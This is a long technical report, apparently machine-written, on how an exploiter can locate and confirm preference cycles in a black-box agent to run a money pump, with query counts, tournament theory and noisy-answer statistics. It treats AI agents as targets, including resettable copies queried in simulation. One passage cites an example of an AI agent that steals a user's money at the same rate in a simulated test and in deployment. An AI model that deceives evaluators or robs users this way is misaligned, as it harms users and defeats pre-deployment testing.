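# Adaptive Query Strategies for Locating Preference Cycles in a Black-Box Agent

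## Preference cycles, money pumps and the query model

A preference cycle is a chain of options in which an agent prefers each one to the next and the last one to the first. Decision theorists have argued about such cycles since the 1950s, because a trader can charge an agent with cyclic preferences for one swap after another until the agent has its original option back and less money. They call the scheme, and sometimes its victim, a money pump. To run one, the trader has to know where the cycle lies. Anyone facing an unfamiliar agent, whether a person, a firm or an AI system, has to find the cycle by asking questions, and may need many.

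The first published example is about academic jobs. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, described a Mr. S. and a cynical department head, and credited the idea to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, retells the story with a dean who charges $20 a trade. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B because the higher rank matters more to him than $500, and he prefers B to C for the same reason. But he prefers C to A, because a $1,000 difference in salary matters more to him than the difference in rank.

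The candidate starts with contract A. The dean offers him C in exchange for A and $20, and he accepts. The dean then offers B for C and another $20, and he accepts again. Finally, the dean offers A for B and $20. The candidate accepts and is back to holding A, but has paid $60. The dean has B and C again and can repeat the trades. Each trade is a leg of the pump, and each $20 is a premium.

In both versions of the story, the dean knows the candidate's preferences before making the first offer. Gustafsson's dean learns them from "a little birdie". An exploiter, meaning a party who questions an agent to profit from its inconsistencies, usually doesn't know the agent's preferences in advance.

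### Cycles, tournaments and reversals

The candidate's preferences form a cyclic triple, a cycle of three options. This is the shortest possible cycle if "prefers" means strictly prefers. Longer cycles have no length limit, and Gustafsson constructs a money pump for a cycle of any length.

A tournament is a graph with one arrow between every pair of options, pointing from the winner to the loser. For example, a tournament on four options could have the arrows A → B, B → C, C → D, D → A, A → C and B → D. The first four arrows form a cycle of four. Two triples are also cyclic, A → B → D → A and A → C → D → A. The other two triples, ABC and BCD, contain no cycle.

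Five of the six arrows agree with the ranking A, B, C, D. The exception is the arrow from D to A, and reversing it would make the tournament transitive, which means free of cycles and in agreement with a single ranking. An exploiter who compared only A with B, B with C and C with D would find that ranking and stop without detecting a cycle. Sorting methods in general have this problem. Haddenhorst, Bengs and Hüllermeier (2021) point out in *On testing transitivity in online preference learning* that an algorithm that sorts options by comparing them always produces a complete ranking, even when there are cycles, in which case the ranking depends heavily on the order of the comparisons.

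A preference reversal occurs when an agent chooses A over B but puts a higher price on B. Suppose it values A at $40 and B at $60. If it acts on those prices, it will choose B over $50 and $50 over A, so the reversal amounts to a cyclic triple of A, B and $50.

### What the philosophers' argument needs

Gustafsson aims to defend expected utility theory, on which a rational agent ranks uncertain prospects by their probability-weighted utility, and he takes its axioms one at a time. A money-pump argument for a requirement of rationality, as he states it, shows that an agent who breaks the requirement but is otherwise rational would, in some possible situation, pay for something it could have kept for nothing, despite knowing the whole set-up beforehand. One possible situation is enough, and a loss of one cent would serve the argument as well as a loss of $60. He considers it irrelevant how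 likely anyone is to meet such a dean, and he does not claim that cyclic preferences harm the people who have them in practice.

Nearly all of this changes for an exploiter. The philosopher stipulates the options and the preferences over them, but the exploiter has to find three suitable options among perhaps thousands, and a pump that yields only a cent isn't worth the time. In *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) require that the exploiter have no information the agent lacks, since losing money to somebody better informed is no sign of irrationality. An exploiter out for profit has no reason to respect that condition, and after a few thousand questions may well have a better record of the agent's preferences than the agent does.

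### The query model

Most of the formal model comes from work on dueling bandits, in which a learner repeatedly picks two options from a list and sees only which one wins. In the version that Haddenhorst and colleagues use, there are no ties. Each pair has a fixed, unknown probability that one option beats the other, and every answer is an independent draw. The learner may use all earlier answers to choose the next pair, which makes the strategy adaptive. A strategy's efficiency is measured by the number of comparisons it makes before it stops.

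When an exploiter takes the learner's place, each comparison is a choice query, in which the exploiter offers two options and records which one the agent takes. Each offer counts as one query, so offering the same pair ten times counts as ten queries.

Choice queries show the direction of a preference but not its size. The dean has to know that the candidate prefers C to A by at least $20, so he needs price queries, in which he asks the agent what an option is worth to it or whether it would trade at a stated price. The agent answers the second kind with only a yes or a no. If the highest premium the agent will pay is between $0 and $64, an exploiter who halves the interval with each query knows it to within a dollar after six queries, because 64 / 2⁶ = 1 (own calculation, for an agent that answers reliably).

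The agent is a black box because the exploiter sees only its answers. In practice, an exploiter can have more access than this. Before a language model picks a one-token answer, it computes a score, called a logit, for each label on the menu, and *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) treats those scores as an index of utility. An exploiter who could read them would learn from one query how strongly the model prefers one option to another, while a black-box exploiter has to repeat the question many times. The scores do not rule out cycles, because A's score can differ between a menu with B and a menu with C. An exploiter can also have less access. The adversary in *Profit is the Red Team* (2026) trains for profit against a target agent in repeated two-player economic games, and its only feedback is a single number at the end of each episode. It can learn from this number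 that a way of playing was profitable, but not which of the target's choices was the mistake.

A reliable agent always gives the same answer to the same query, so one query settles a pair. Many agents give varying answers. For them, "A beats B" means that the agent takes A more than half the time, and the margin, h, is the probability of the more common answer minus one half. An agent that takes A 70 times in 100 therefore has a margin of 0.2 on that pair. Random variation can make answers look cyclic when no cycle exists, but *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that for every pairing of language model and dataset it tested, no single ranking plus independent random error could account for the choices. This finding does not establish a preference cycle, because it concerns strong stochastic transitivity, a strict condition that can fail without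 one. For example, the condition fails if an agent takes A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70% of the time and A over C only 60% of the time, even though A still beats C.

### What a resettable copy changes

Even without noise, a person's choices can form a cycle because they are made at different times. Davidson and colleagues noticed that each choice may come from a ranking that was consistent at that moment. Someone who takes A over B on Monday, B over C on Tuesday and C over A on Wednesday may simply have changed their mind. If a preference were only a single act of choice, they wrote, nobody could ever prove how a person ranks more than two options. They therefore treated choices as evidence of a lasting disposition, though a change of mind could overturn that evidence.

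With an AI agent, a cleaner solution may be to query a resettable copy, which the exploiter can return to the same starting state after every query. No time passes for the copy between the question about A and B and the question about C and A. It has no memory of earlier questions, so it cannot repeat itself for the sake of consistency or notice that someone is leading it round a loop. If its output involves chance, its answers will still vary, but they will be independent draws, as the dueling-bandits model assumes. A person who remembers earlier questions rarely gives independent answers.

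*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) notes that institutions already test AI agents extensively in simulated environments. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) studies agents that others can simulate faithfully by running a copy, and assumes that an agent inside a good enough simulation cannot tell it from reality. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) observes that an agent tested this way later acts in the real world without knowing what it did in the test.

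Resetting an agent does not make it trusting. In an example from *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025), an AI agent handles a user's money. Investing the money is worth 1 to the agent, and stealing it is worth 3. The user runs the agent once in simulation before deploying it. The agent cannot tell the two runs apart, so it has to steal with the same probability in both. It is suspicious from the start, and a reset removes only the suspicion that the queries themselves would build up. This helps the exploiter, because an agent that cannot distinguish the copy's situation from its own will answer real offers at the same rates as the copy answered the queries. A real sequence of trades may look different to the agent, however, since a deployed agent may remember the earlier trades or refuse the later ones.

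### Four tasks that look like one

Someone who claims to have "found" cyclic preferences may have shown that a cycle exists, located one, confirmed it, or made money from it. These tasks take different amounts of work, and completing one can leave almost all the work of the next still to do.

Whether some cycle exists is a yes-or-no statistical question. The procedure of Haddenhorst and colleagues tests weak stochastic transitivity, the condition that if A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time. Its result is "holds" or "violated", with no options named. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, likewise develop tests for the presence of cyclical preferences among subsets of the items. The four-option tournament above shows how a cycle can be detected without being traced. Its options win 2, 2, 1 and 1 comparisons,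 whereas in a transitive tournament of four they would win 3, 2, 1 and 0. Someone who saw only those totals could work out that a cycle ran through all four options, but not its order or which sets of three formed cyclic triples.

Showing that there is no cycle is a separate problem. The usual tests take transitivity as the null hypothesis, so failing to reject it proves little. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) aims to establish transitivity instead. This may also matter to an exploiter, who could then stop querying the agent and look for another target.

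Locating a cycle means identifying its options in order. The exploiter needs only one cycle and does not have to learn the agent's preferences within the remaining pairs of options, which can save queries.

Confirming a cycle means checking that it reflects the agent's preferences and did not arise by chance in its answers. An agent with no preferences might answer every choice query by tossing a coin. For any three options, its three pairwise answers can form 2³ = 8 equally likely patterns, two of which are cycles, so any given triple appears cyclic with probability 1/4. With 100 options and one query per pair, this agent would show about 40,000 cyclic triples (own calculation), none of them worth trading on.

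To profit from a cycle, an exploiter needs knowledge that the other tasks do not supply, such as how much the agent will pay for each trade. Gustafsson assumes that an agent who strictly prefers one thing to another will give up some amount, perhaps a minimal one, to get it. This is enough for his argument, but a minimal payment may never cover the cost of the search. The exploiter also has to own the options or be able to obtain them. Most people who discover that a stranger has cyclic preferences over professorships could not profit from them because, unlike a dean, they have no professorships to hand out.

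### Why the count matters

With n options there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples. Four options give 6 pairs and 4 triples, a hundred give 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, and a thousand give 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million triples.

The method of asking can greatly change the number of queries needed to find a cycle, as an extreme case shows (own calculation). Suppose a reliable agent follows one ranking of 100 options, except that it prefers the 52nd option to the 50th. Those two and the 51st form the only cyclic triple among the 161,700 possible triples. An exploiter who drew triples at random without repeats, and asked about all three pairs in each, would go through about 80,850 triples on average, or about 242,550 queries. Nearly all of those queries would be repeats, because each pair belongs to 98 triples. An exploiter who recorded every answer and never asked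 about the same pair twice would need at most 4,950 queries.

Even 4,950 questions are a lot when each one costs money. At one cent each, asking about every pair once costs $49.50, which the dean would earn back within one round of the pump. If the agent's answers vary and the exploiter asks about every pair ten times, the cost rises to $495, and the dean would have to take the candidate round the loop nine times before he made a profit.

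## Finding a cycle when every answer is reliable

The number of queries an exploiter needs to find a reliable agent's cycle depends mostly on how many cycles the agent has. If the agent has a single cyclic triple among 100 options, no strategy is guaranteed to find it with many fewer than the 4,950 queries needed to cover every pair. If cycles are common, a few hundred queries are usually enough, and that number hardly changes with ten times as many options.

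### What it takes to rule cycles out

If an agent ranks its options perfectly, numbered from 1 for the best, except that it prefers option 8 to option 3, it still prefers 3 to 4 and 4 to 8, so 3 → 4 → 8 → 3 is a cyclic triple. Options 5, 6 and 7 can each replace 4, which makes four triples. Options ranked above 3 beat both members of the reversed pair, and options ranked below 8 lose to both, so none of them can be part of a cycle. In general, reversing a pair d places apart creates d − 1 cyclic triples. Reversing two neighbours creates none, because the agent then has a different ranking. Reversing a pair two places apart creates exactly one, which is why the cycle was so hard to find in the agent that preferred its 52nd option to its 50th.

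An exploiter must rule out every reversal of this kind to be sure that an agent has no cycles. Suppose all the answers so far agree with one ranking, but the exploiter has not yet asked about some pairs.

- If an unasked pair is two or more places apart, the agent may prefer the lower option, and that would close a cycle through any option in between. Every unasked pair must therefore consist of neighbours.
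- Two unasked pairs cannot share an option. If 4 against 5 and 5 against 6 are both open, the agent may prefer 6 to 5 and 5 to 4. It has already chosen 4 over 6, so 4 → 6 → 5 → 4 would be a cycle.
- Unasked pairs of neighbours that share no option are harmless. Whatever the agent would answer, the result is the same ranking with some neighbours swapped.

A list of n options can contain at most ⌊n/2⌋ such pairs (n/2 rounded down). Certainty therefore requires at least n(n − 1)/2 − ⌊n/2⌋ queries, which is 4,900 for 100 options and 499,000 for 1,000 (own calculation).

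With three options, two queries can be enough to rule out a cycle. If A and B both beat C, there is no cycle whichever of A and B the agent prefers. But if A beats B and B beats C, the exploiter also has to ask about A and C, which are two places apart, because a preference for C over A would complete a cycle. With four options, four queries can be enough if they show that A and B each beat C and D, since the exploiter then doesn't need to ask about A–B or C–D. Skipping queries this way takes some luck, because the exploiter doesn't know beforehand which options are neighbours in the ranking.

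Haddenhorst and colleagues use the same idea to shorten their transitivity test. They call a pair negligible if every other option either beats both members or loses to both, and the improved test stops once all the undecided pairs are negligible. They say that ⌊(m + 1)/3⌋ pairs can be left out for m options. That gives one pair for four options, although the example above leaves out two. Their formula instead gives the smallest number of non-overlapping neighbouring pairs that leaves no room for another (own calculation). With four options, leaving out the middle pair, B–C, means that neither A–B nor C–D can be left out. The test therefore leaves out ⌊(m + 1)/3⌋ pairs with the worst choice of pairs and ⌊m/2⌋ with the best.

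Either way, the saving is small. Yuster remarks in *Finding and counting small tournaments in large tournaments* that one must read the entire input to decide whether a tournament is transitive. He is concerned with how fast the work grows, and the number of pairs to query still grows with n² after n/2 of them are left out.

Some related questions take just as many queries. *Query Complexity of Tournament Solutions* (Dey, 2018) counts the queries needed to find the "best" options in a tournament under various definitions. The definition that needs the fewest is an option that beats all the others. If there is one, 2n − ⌊log₂ n⌋ − 2 queries will find it, or 192 for 100 options, but the agent may still have cycles among the rest. Finding the options with the most wins can take all n(n − 1)/2 queries. Dey proves this by placing an odd number of options in a circle and letting each one beat the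 half of the others that follows it clockwise, so that all of them tie for the most wins. If a single result is reversed, the option that lost the win drops out of the tie, so an algorithm that skips even one pair can get the answer wrong.

Dey also proves that the number of queries needed to find the top cycle, the smallest group of options that all beat everything outside it, must grow with n². Finding the top cycle is closer to the exploiter's problem, because a top cycle with more than one member has a cycle running through all of them. But if the top cycle has at most some fixed number of members, Dey's algorithm finds it with a number of queries that grows only as n log n.

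Cycles are about as easy to find in Dey's circle as in any tournament, so these bounds do not show that finding a cycle is hard. The circle contains (n + 1)n(n − 1)/24 cyclic triples, which is the most that any tournament can have according to *Acyclic subgraphs with high chromatic number* (2018). With 99 options, 40,425 of the 156,849 triples are cyclic, so an exploiter who tried triples at random would need about four tries on average (own calculation). Naming the winners is hard in this circle because the options are so evenly matched, which also makes cycles plentiful.

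### Rank, probe, shrink

An exploiter who doesn't know whether cycles are rare or common can use a three-stage strategy. The exploiter never asks about the same pair twice, so the strategy takes at most n(n − 1)/2 queries.

The first stage ranks the options by binary insertion. The exploiter starts with a list of one option and inserts the others one at a time. It queries each new option against the middle option in the list, then against the middle of the half where it belongs, and so on until only one gap is left. Inserting the kth option takes at most log₂ k queries, rounded up, so ranking 100 options takes at most 573 (own calculation).

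Like other sorting methods, this one reveals no cycle. Each new option goes below everything that beat it and above everything it beat, and later insertions never reorder the options already on the list, so all the answers agree with the final list. The ranking is still useful because the exploiter has compared every option with its neighbours, and each option beats the one below it. Graph theorists call such a chain a Hamiltonian path, and Dey cites earlier work that used sorting algorithms to find one.

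In the second stage, the exploiter asks about randomly chosen pairs it has not yet asked about. The option higher on the list should win, and as long as it does, the exploiter has found no cycle and keeps asking. When the lower option wins, the exploiter has a cycle, which runs down the list from the higher option to the lower one and then returns directly to the higher one.

This cycle may be long, and a long cycle means many trades. The third stage shrinks it to a triple. Suppose the chain runs from A to J and the agent has just chosen J over A. It prefers A to B and J to A, so somewhere between B and J the options stop losing to A and start beating it. The exploiter looks for that point by halving:

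1. A against F, the middle of the stretch from B to J. The agent takes A.
2. A against H. The agent takes H.
3. A against G. The agent takes G.

A beats F, F beats G because they are neighbours in the chain, and G beats A, so three queries have reduced the cycle of ten to a cyclic triple. In general, a cycle of length L takes at most log₂(L − 2) queries, rounded up, because L − 2 steps separate the known win from the known loss and each query halves that number. A cycle through all 100 options would take at most seven queries (own calculation).

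The halving works on any cycle, so every cycle in a tournament contains a cyclic triple. *On high-dimensional acyclic tournaments* (2013) lists three equivalent conditions for a tournament: it has no cyclic triples, it has no cycles, and it agrees with a ranking of all the options.

For the agent with one cyclic triple among its 100 options, the ranking ends with those three options next to each other, and exactly one unasked pair contradicts it. At least 4,377 pairs are still unasked, so random probing takes about 2,190 queries on average, and the whole search takes about 2,750 (own calculation). That is a little over half the number of pairs, whereas drawing separate triples took 242,550 queries.

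An exploiter who guesses that any reversal will be between options close together could do much better by first probing the 98 pairs that are two places apart. But an agent with only long-range reversals may pass all 98 probes, whereas random probing can find reversals at any distance.

The strategy needs the most queries when the agent has no cycles. The exploiter could have skipped only the pairs of neighbours in the ranking, but binary insertion has already compared them all. Proving that the agent is transitive therefore requires comparing every remaining pair, for a total of 4,950 queries.

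Most exploiters would not need proof that the agent has no cycle. If the agent's answers contradicted the list on at least 2% of the unasked pairs, 150 random probes would have at most about a 5% chance of finding no contradiction (own calculation). After 150 such probes without a contradiction, it may be reasonable to move on to another agent.

### When cycles are common

Fox and Sudakov (2008), in *Unavoidable patterns*, call a tournament on n options ε-far from transitive if making it agree with a ranking requires reversing at least εn² arrows. They prove that such a tournament contains at least cε²n³ cyclic triples, where c is a constant independent of ε and n. An agent whose preferences are far from any ranking therefore has many cyclic triples, rather than only a few long cycles.

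They prove it by turning the statement round and showing that a tournament with only t cyclic triples is close to a ranking. The argument works much like the sorting method quicksort:

1. Choose one option, v, as a pivot. Put everything that beats v to its left and everything v beats to its right.
2. Some arrows may run from the right-hand group back to the left-hand group. Each of them closes a cyclic triple through v, so there are exactly as many of these arrows as there are cyclic triples containing v. Reverse them all.
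3. Do the same inside each group, and stop when the groups are small.

The number of reversed arrows depends on the pivot. A good pivot is in few cyclic triples and splits the options fairly evenly. Fox and Sudakov show that more than n/3 − 2 of the options have at least n/6 wins and at least n/6 losses. By averaging, at least one of these options is in at most 18t/n cyclic triples. With such pivots, each group has at most five-sixths as many options as the one it came from, and all the splits together reverse at most 18√(nt) arrows. When a group has at most 36√(t/n) options, they stop splitting it and reverse at most half of its arrows, which is enough to remove all cycles from any tournament. This adds at most 9√(nt) reversals, for a total of at most 27√(nt).

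If the tournament is ε-far, then 27√(nt) is at least εn², so t is at least ε²n³/729. We can therefore take c = 1/729 (own calculation from their bound). They did not seriously try to optimise their constants, and 1/729 is very conservative.

There are about n³/6 triples, so the share that are cyclic is at least 6cε², which does not depend on n. For a fixed ε, an exploiter who tests random triples therefore needs no more of them on average with a million options than with a thousand. Fox and Sudakov also show that a tournament with εn³ cyclic triples is at least ε/3-far from transitive.

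Bender and Ron had already given a similar result for directed graphs in general, including those in which some pairs have no arrow. Their algorithm, in *Testing Properties of Directed Graphs*, distinguishes graphs without cycles from graphs that are far from cycle-free. It queries one pair at a time and needs about 1/ε² queries, up to logarithmic factors, regardless of the graph's size. It never rejects a graph without cycles, so when it rejects a graph, the answers it has received contain a cycle that an exploiter could use.

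In rank, probe, shrink, any ranking contradicts at least εn² of an ε-far agent's pairwise preferences, which is more than a 2ε share of them. The probing stage therefore takes at most 1/(2ε) queries on average (own calculation), far fewer than 1/ε² when ε is small. But the ranking stage takes about n log₂ n queries, which grows with the length of the list.

### Ninety-nine options in eleven blocks

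Fox and Sudakov also give a construction showing that their bound cannot be improved except in the constant. A version with 99 options is small enough to calculate by hand, and the figures for it below are this report's own calculations. The options form eleven blocks of nine, and every option in an earlier block beats every option in a later one. Each block contains three groups of three. Every option in the first group beats every option in the second, and likewise the second group beats the third and the third beats the first. Within each group, the agent has an ordinary ranking.

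A cyclic triple must contain one option from each group of a single block, so each block has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 cyclic triples. The total is 297 out of 156,849 triples. Removing all cycles requires reversing nine arrows in each block, or 99 in total, and since n² is 9,801, ε is 1/99. The construction has 3ε²n³ cyclic triples whatever its size, so no lemma could guarantee more than a constant multiple of ε²n³. With c = 1/729, the lemma would guarantee only 0.14 of a triple here, so the exploiter can use it to predict how the number of queries grows, but not to decide how many queries to allow.

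About one triple in 528 is cyclic, so an exploiter who draws triples at random and makes three fresh queries about each needs about 1,584 queries on average.

Ranking the 99 options takes at most 566 queries, which leaves at least 4,285 pairs unasked. Whatever the ranking, the agent's answers on at least 99 of those pairs contradict it, so probing for a contradiction takes about 43 more queries on average. The blocks stay together in the ranking, so the resulting cycle has at most nine options, and shrinking it takes at most three queries. The total is roughly 610 queries.

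The exploiter can do better still by picking 16 options at random and asking about all 120 pairs among them. The 16 options contain 560 triples, so the expected number of cyclic triples is 560/528, or about 1.06. Testing triples separately would take 1,584 queries to reach an expected number of one.

Batching takes fewer queries because it reuses answers. When the exploiter draws triples separately, each answer helps to check only one triple. In a batch of 16, each pair belongs to 14 triples, so each answer helps to check all 14. Larger batches reuse answers more, but they require more queries before the exploiter can stop.

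The expected number of cyclic triples per batch is about one, but they cluster in this construction, so some batches contain several and others contain none. For example, two options from one group of a block, with one from each of the other two groups, make two cyclic triples. About 56% of batches contain at least one, so an exploiter who kept drawing batches would need just under two on average, or about 215 queries. This figure is slightly too high, because the exploiter can rank the 16 options with at most 49 queries, then probe, and stop at the first contradiction.

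The next table compares the strategies on this agent and on one with ten times as many options in the same eleven blocks, so that ε does not change.

| Strategy | Queries, 99 options | Queries, 990 options |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 4,851 | 489,555 |
| Separate random triples (average) | 1,584 | 1,629 |
| Rank, probe, shrink (average, at most) | about 610 | about 8,930 |
| Random batches of 16 (average) | about 215 | about 245 |

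With 990 options, the ranking alone may take 8,877 queries, almost all of them used to order options outside the cycle the exploiter finds. But batches are likely to miss a rare cycle. If 100 options contain one cyclic triple, a batch of 16 has about one chance in 290 of including it.

An exploiter who doesn't know how common cycles are should probably start with a batch or two. If the first batch has no cycles, its 16 options are already in order, and the exploiter can insert the other options into that list.

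Once every pair in a batch has been asked about, the win totals can be used to find a cyclic triple. In a tournament with cycles, at least two options have the same number of wins. Call them A and B, and suppose A beats B. B has as many wins as A, and A's wins include B itself, so B must beat some option C that A does not. C therefore beats A, so A, B and C form a cyclic triple. The totals also give the number of cyclic triples. As Yuster notes, an option with w wins is at the top of w(w − 1)/2 transitive triples. Adding these up over all the options gives the number of transitive triples, and the remaining triples are cyclic. For the four-option tournament with 2, 2, 1 and 1 wins, the sum is 2, so two of the four triples are cyclic.

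### Queries that rank several options at once

Many agents can rank a whole list when asked. Ranking k options settles k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so one query about 16 options would replace 120 choice queries. *BLITZRANK* (Agrawal, Nguyen and Kiela, 2026) uses this to pick the best few options from a long list with few queries, mainly for language models that sort search results. The paper illustrates the idea with a puzzle about 25 horses that can race five at a time. Seven races are enough to find the fastest three, because each race settles ten pairs and the other results needed can be inferred. If one horse beats a second and the second beats a third, the first doesn't need to race the third.

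That inference is a problem for an exploiter because BlitzRank does not query the pairs it fills in by transitivity, and any of them could hide a reversal. When the algorithm does come across a cycle, it merges the members into a tie, which is a good lead for an exploiter, but it can finish without finding every cycle.

Another drawback of ordered lists is that a single list never contains a cycle. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has to drop one of these preferences to put all three options in one list. Two lists could form a cycle only if they ranked two shared options in opposite orders, which a reliable agent with fixed preferences between pairs never does. The exploiter therefore needs at least three lists, for example one with A above B, one with B above C and one with C above A.

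Covering all 4,851 pairs of 99 options would take at least 41 lists of 16 (own calculation), compared with 4,851 choice queries. But the order of two options in a long list may not match the agent's choice between just those two, and a trader will offer it only two at a time. It seems safer to use lists to find a likely cycle and then check it with three choice queries.

The length of the list may also matter. When GPT-4.1 sorted 100 documents for each of 43 searches, Agrawal and colleagues found more documents in cycles with lists of 20 than with lists of 10. They suggest that the model loses track of the middle of a long list. But the runs with lists of 20 also settled about twice as many pairs, roughly 1,250 against 600 counting repeats (own calculation), and that alone would reveal more cycles. Agrawal and colleagues also assume that the agent always gives the same answer to a given comparison,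 and they warn that one wrong answer could merge a long chain of options into a single tie.

### Agents that answer few pairs

So far we have assumed that the agent has a preference between any two options, but many real agents don't. For example, someone on a barter site may name a few things they would take for their bicycle and have no view on the thousands of others.

If the exploiter knows which pairs the agent will compare, it can still rank the items, though the ranking may have gaps. *Finding an Unknown Acyclic Orientation of a Given Graph* (Pikhurko, 2009) studies how many of the available pairs must be queried to learn which item is preferred in every one of them, assuming there is no cycle. If every pair is available, this is ordinary sorting. The paper shows that one can choose about n^(3/2) pairs in advance, up to a logarithmic factor, whose answers will imply all but roughly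 n²/4 of the others. An exploiter can't assume there is no cycle, so the implied answers are only predictions, and each pair with a predicted answer is worth probing.

Missing pairs also weaken the guarantee about triples. *The Removal Lemma for Tournaments* (Fox, Gishboliner and colleagues, 2018) points out that the Fox–Sudakov bound relies on every pair having an arrow. In directed graphs generally, the share of triples that are cyclic can fall below any fixed power of ε, even when removing all the cyclic triples would take εn² changes. Bender and Ron's method still works on such graphs because it accepts cycles of any length.

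It stops being useful when nearly all the pairs are missing. If there are 1,000 options and each beats only three others, only 3,000 of the 499,500 pairs have an arrow, and an exploiter who picked pairs at random would get about 166 blank answers for each useful one (own calculation). An open question, such as "Name something you like less than this", makes more sense. Computer scientists model this by giving each option a short list of the options it beats. Each query reveals one entry, and the exploiter cannot look up which options beat a given one. Far from acyclic now means that the exploiter would have to delete at least an ε share of the dn possible arrows to remove every cycle, where d is the maximum length of a list.

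In this model the number of queries needed does grow with n. Chen, Randolph and colleagues (2019), in *A Lower Bound on Cycle-Finding in Sparse Digraphs*, explain the simplest reason, which goes back to Bender and Ron. Divide the options into two random halves, and let each option beat a few random options in the other half. To complete a cycle, the exploiter must return to an option that has already appeared. As in the birthday paradox, this is unlikely before about √n queries. This is true even when the graph has short cycles, and a graph that is far from acyclic must contain very short ones. In a full tournament, the exploiter can pick any three options and ask about the pair that would close the loop, but here that pair usually has no arrow.

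On this graph, an exploiter who follows arrows at random will run into a cycle after about √n steps. Chen and colleagues block that approach by adding decoys, which are layers of options that never lead back to the options on cycles. Many of the arrows from the options on cycles lead into these layers. An exploiter cannot tell the two kinds of option apart by looking at their lists and soon wanders into the decoys. This raises the bound to about n^(5/9).

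In *Near-Linear Lower Bounds for Testing Directed Acyclicity*, Czumaj, Peng and Wang (2026) prove a much stronger lower bound by surrounding the cyclic part with many levels of decoys, each resembling the levels beneath it. They show that for any exponent below 1, there is a fixed ε for which the number of queries must grow at least as fast as the number of options raised to that exponent. Their bound covers algorithms that only have to decide whether the graph is acyclic, without showing a cycle, so it applies to exploiters too. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a million options would need 1,000 queries by the birthday argument, about 2,150 by the bound of Chen and colleagues, and about 250,000 with an exponent of 0.9 (own calculation).

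Yoshida claimed an intermediate result earlier in 2026, with an exponent of two-thirds for algorithms that must produce a cycle. Czumaj and colleagues could not verify the proof, and they describe a simple algorithm that finds cycles in Yoshida's supposedly hard graphs with about √n queries. They also rule out a strategy proposed by Chen and colleagues, which explores outwards level by level from a few random starting options, because on some graphs it has to look at a fixed share of all the options.

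Nobody has found a strategy for this model whose query count grows more slowly than n, and nobody has proved that none exists for a given ε and d. An exploiter can always read all the lists, which takes at most dn queries. For 1,000 options with three entries each, that is 3,000 queries, far fewer than the 499,000 needed to confirm that an agent with a preference between every pair has no cycles.

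## Telling a real cycle from noisy answers

One wrong answer can make a consistent ranking look like a cycle. Suppose an agent ranks A above B and B above C, but gives the wrong answer to 10% of choice queries at random. If an exploiter asks about each pair once, the answers can form a cycle in two ways (own calculation):

- The agent answers correctly on A–B and B–C but takes C over A. The probability of this is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 8.1%.
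- It gets A–B and B–C wrong and correctly takes A over C. The probability of this is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9%.

If each answer has an independent probability e of being wrong, a triple with no real cycle looks cyclic with probability e(1 − e). This is 9% at a 10% error rate and rises to 1/4 for an agent that answers by tossing a coin. With 100 options and a 10% error rate, an agent with no cycles would appear to have about 14,500 cyclic triples.

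Errors also hide real cycles. A cyclic triple looks cyclic only if all three answers are right or all three are wrong, which happens 73% of the time. Suppose 1% of an agent's triples are cyclic. Of 10,000 triples, 100 are cyclic and 73 of those look cyclic, but so do 891 of the 9,900 consistent ones. Only 73 of the 964 apparent cycles, or about 8%, are real.

Ranking the options and then probing for contradictions has the same problem. If 10% of answers are wrong, about 15 of 150 probes will contradict the ranking even when the agent is transitive and the exploiter has ranked its options correctly. A contradiction is therefore only a possible sign of a cycle, and the exploiter has to check it with fresh queries.

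The check should not count the answers that produced the candidate, because the exploiter selected them for looking cyclic. In the more common kind of false alarm, the answer on A and C is always wrong. If the exploiter keeps that answer, asks twice more and goes with the majority, it has a 19% chance of confirming the mistake, because one more error is enough. With three fresh answers, the chance of a wrong majority is 2.8% (own calculation).

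Some experimenters have instead used the direction of cycles to tell real ones from noise. Regret theory, which explains choices by the regret people expect to feel, predicts cycles in one direction only, so economists counted it as evidence for the theory when the predicted cycle was more common than its reverse. Some reasoned that people with transitive preferences would choose at random between options they liked equally, and so would produce both directions equally often. But the agent in the example above produces one direction nine times as often as the other, even though its preferences are not cyclic. In *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010), the psychologists Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober criticise this kind of test because the theory could pass even if the predicted cycle were vanishingly rare, provided its reverse was rarer.

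### Weak, moderate and strong transitivity

An agent whose answers vary might choose A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. For such an agent, transitivity has to be a condition on choice probabilities.

- Weak stochastic transitivity requires it to take A over C at least 50% of the time.
- Moderate stochastic transitivity requires at least 70%, the smaller of the two figures.
- Strong stochastic transitivity requires at least 80%, the larger of the two.

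Lee and Chen (2026) point out in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* that most statistical models of comparisons assume some form of stochastic transitivity. The Bradley–Terry model, for example, gives each option a positive score and sets the odds of A beating B to the ratio of their scores. The odds therefore multiply along a chain. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, the model puts the odds of A beating C at 7/3 × 4 = 28/3, or a probability of about 90% (own calculation). No choice of scores can represent a majority cycle, so an exploiter who looked only at the fitted model would never see one.

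The weak condition is the one that matters to an exploiter because, if no pair is split exactly 50–50, it fails only when the agent's majority choices contain a cycle. The other two conditions can fail without one.

The weak condition is also the only one of the three that can be tested with a limited number of queries. Haddenhorst and colleagues assume that the probability for every pair differs from 50% by more than some known h. This is enough for the weak condition, whose only threshold is 50%. The thresholds for the other two depend on the agent's other probabilities. If the agent takes A over B and B over C 70% of the time each, a test of strong transitivity must determine whether it takes A over C at least 70% of the time, and the true figure could still be 69.9%.

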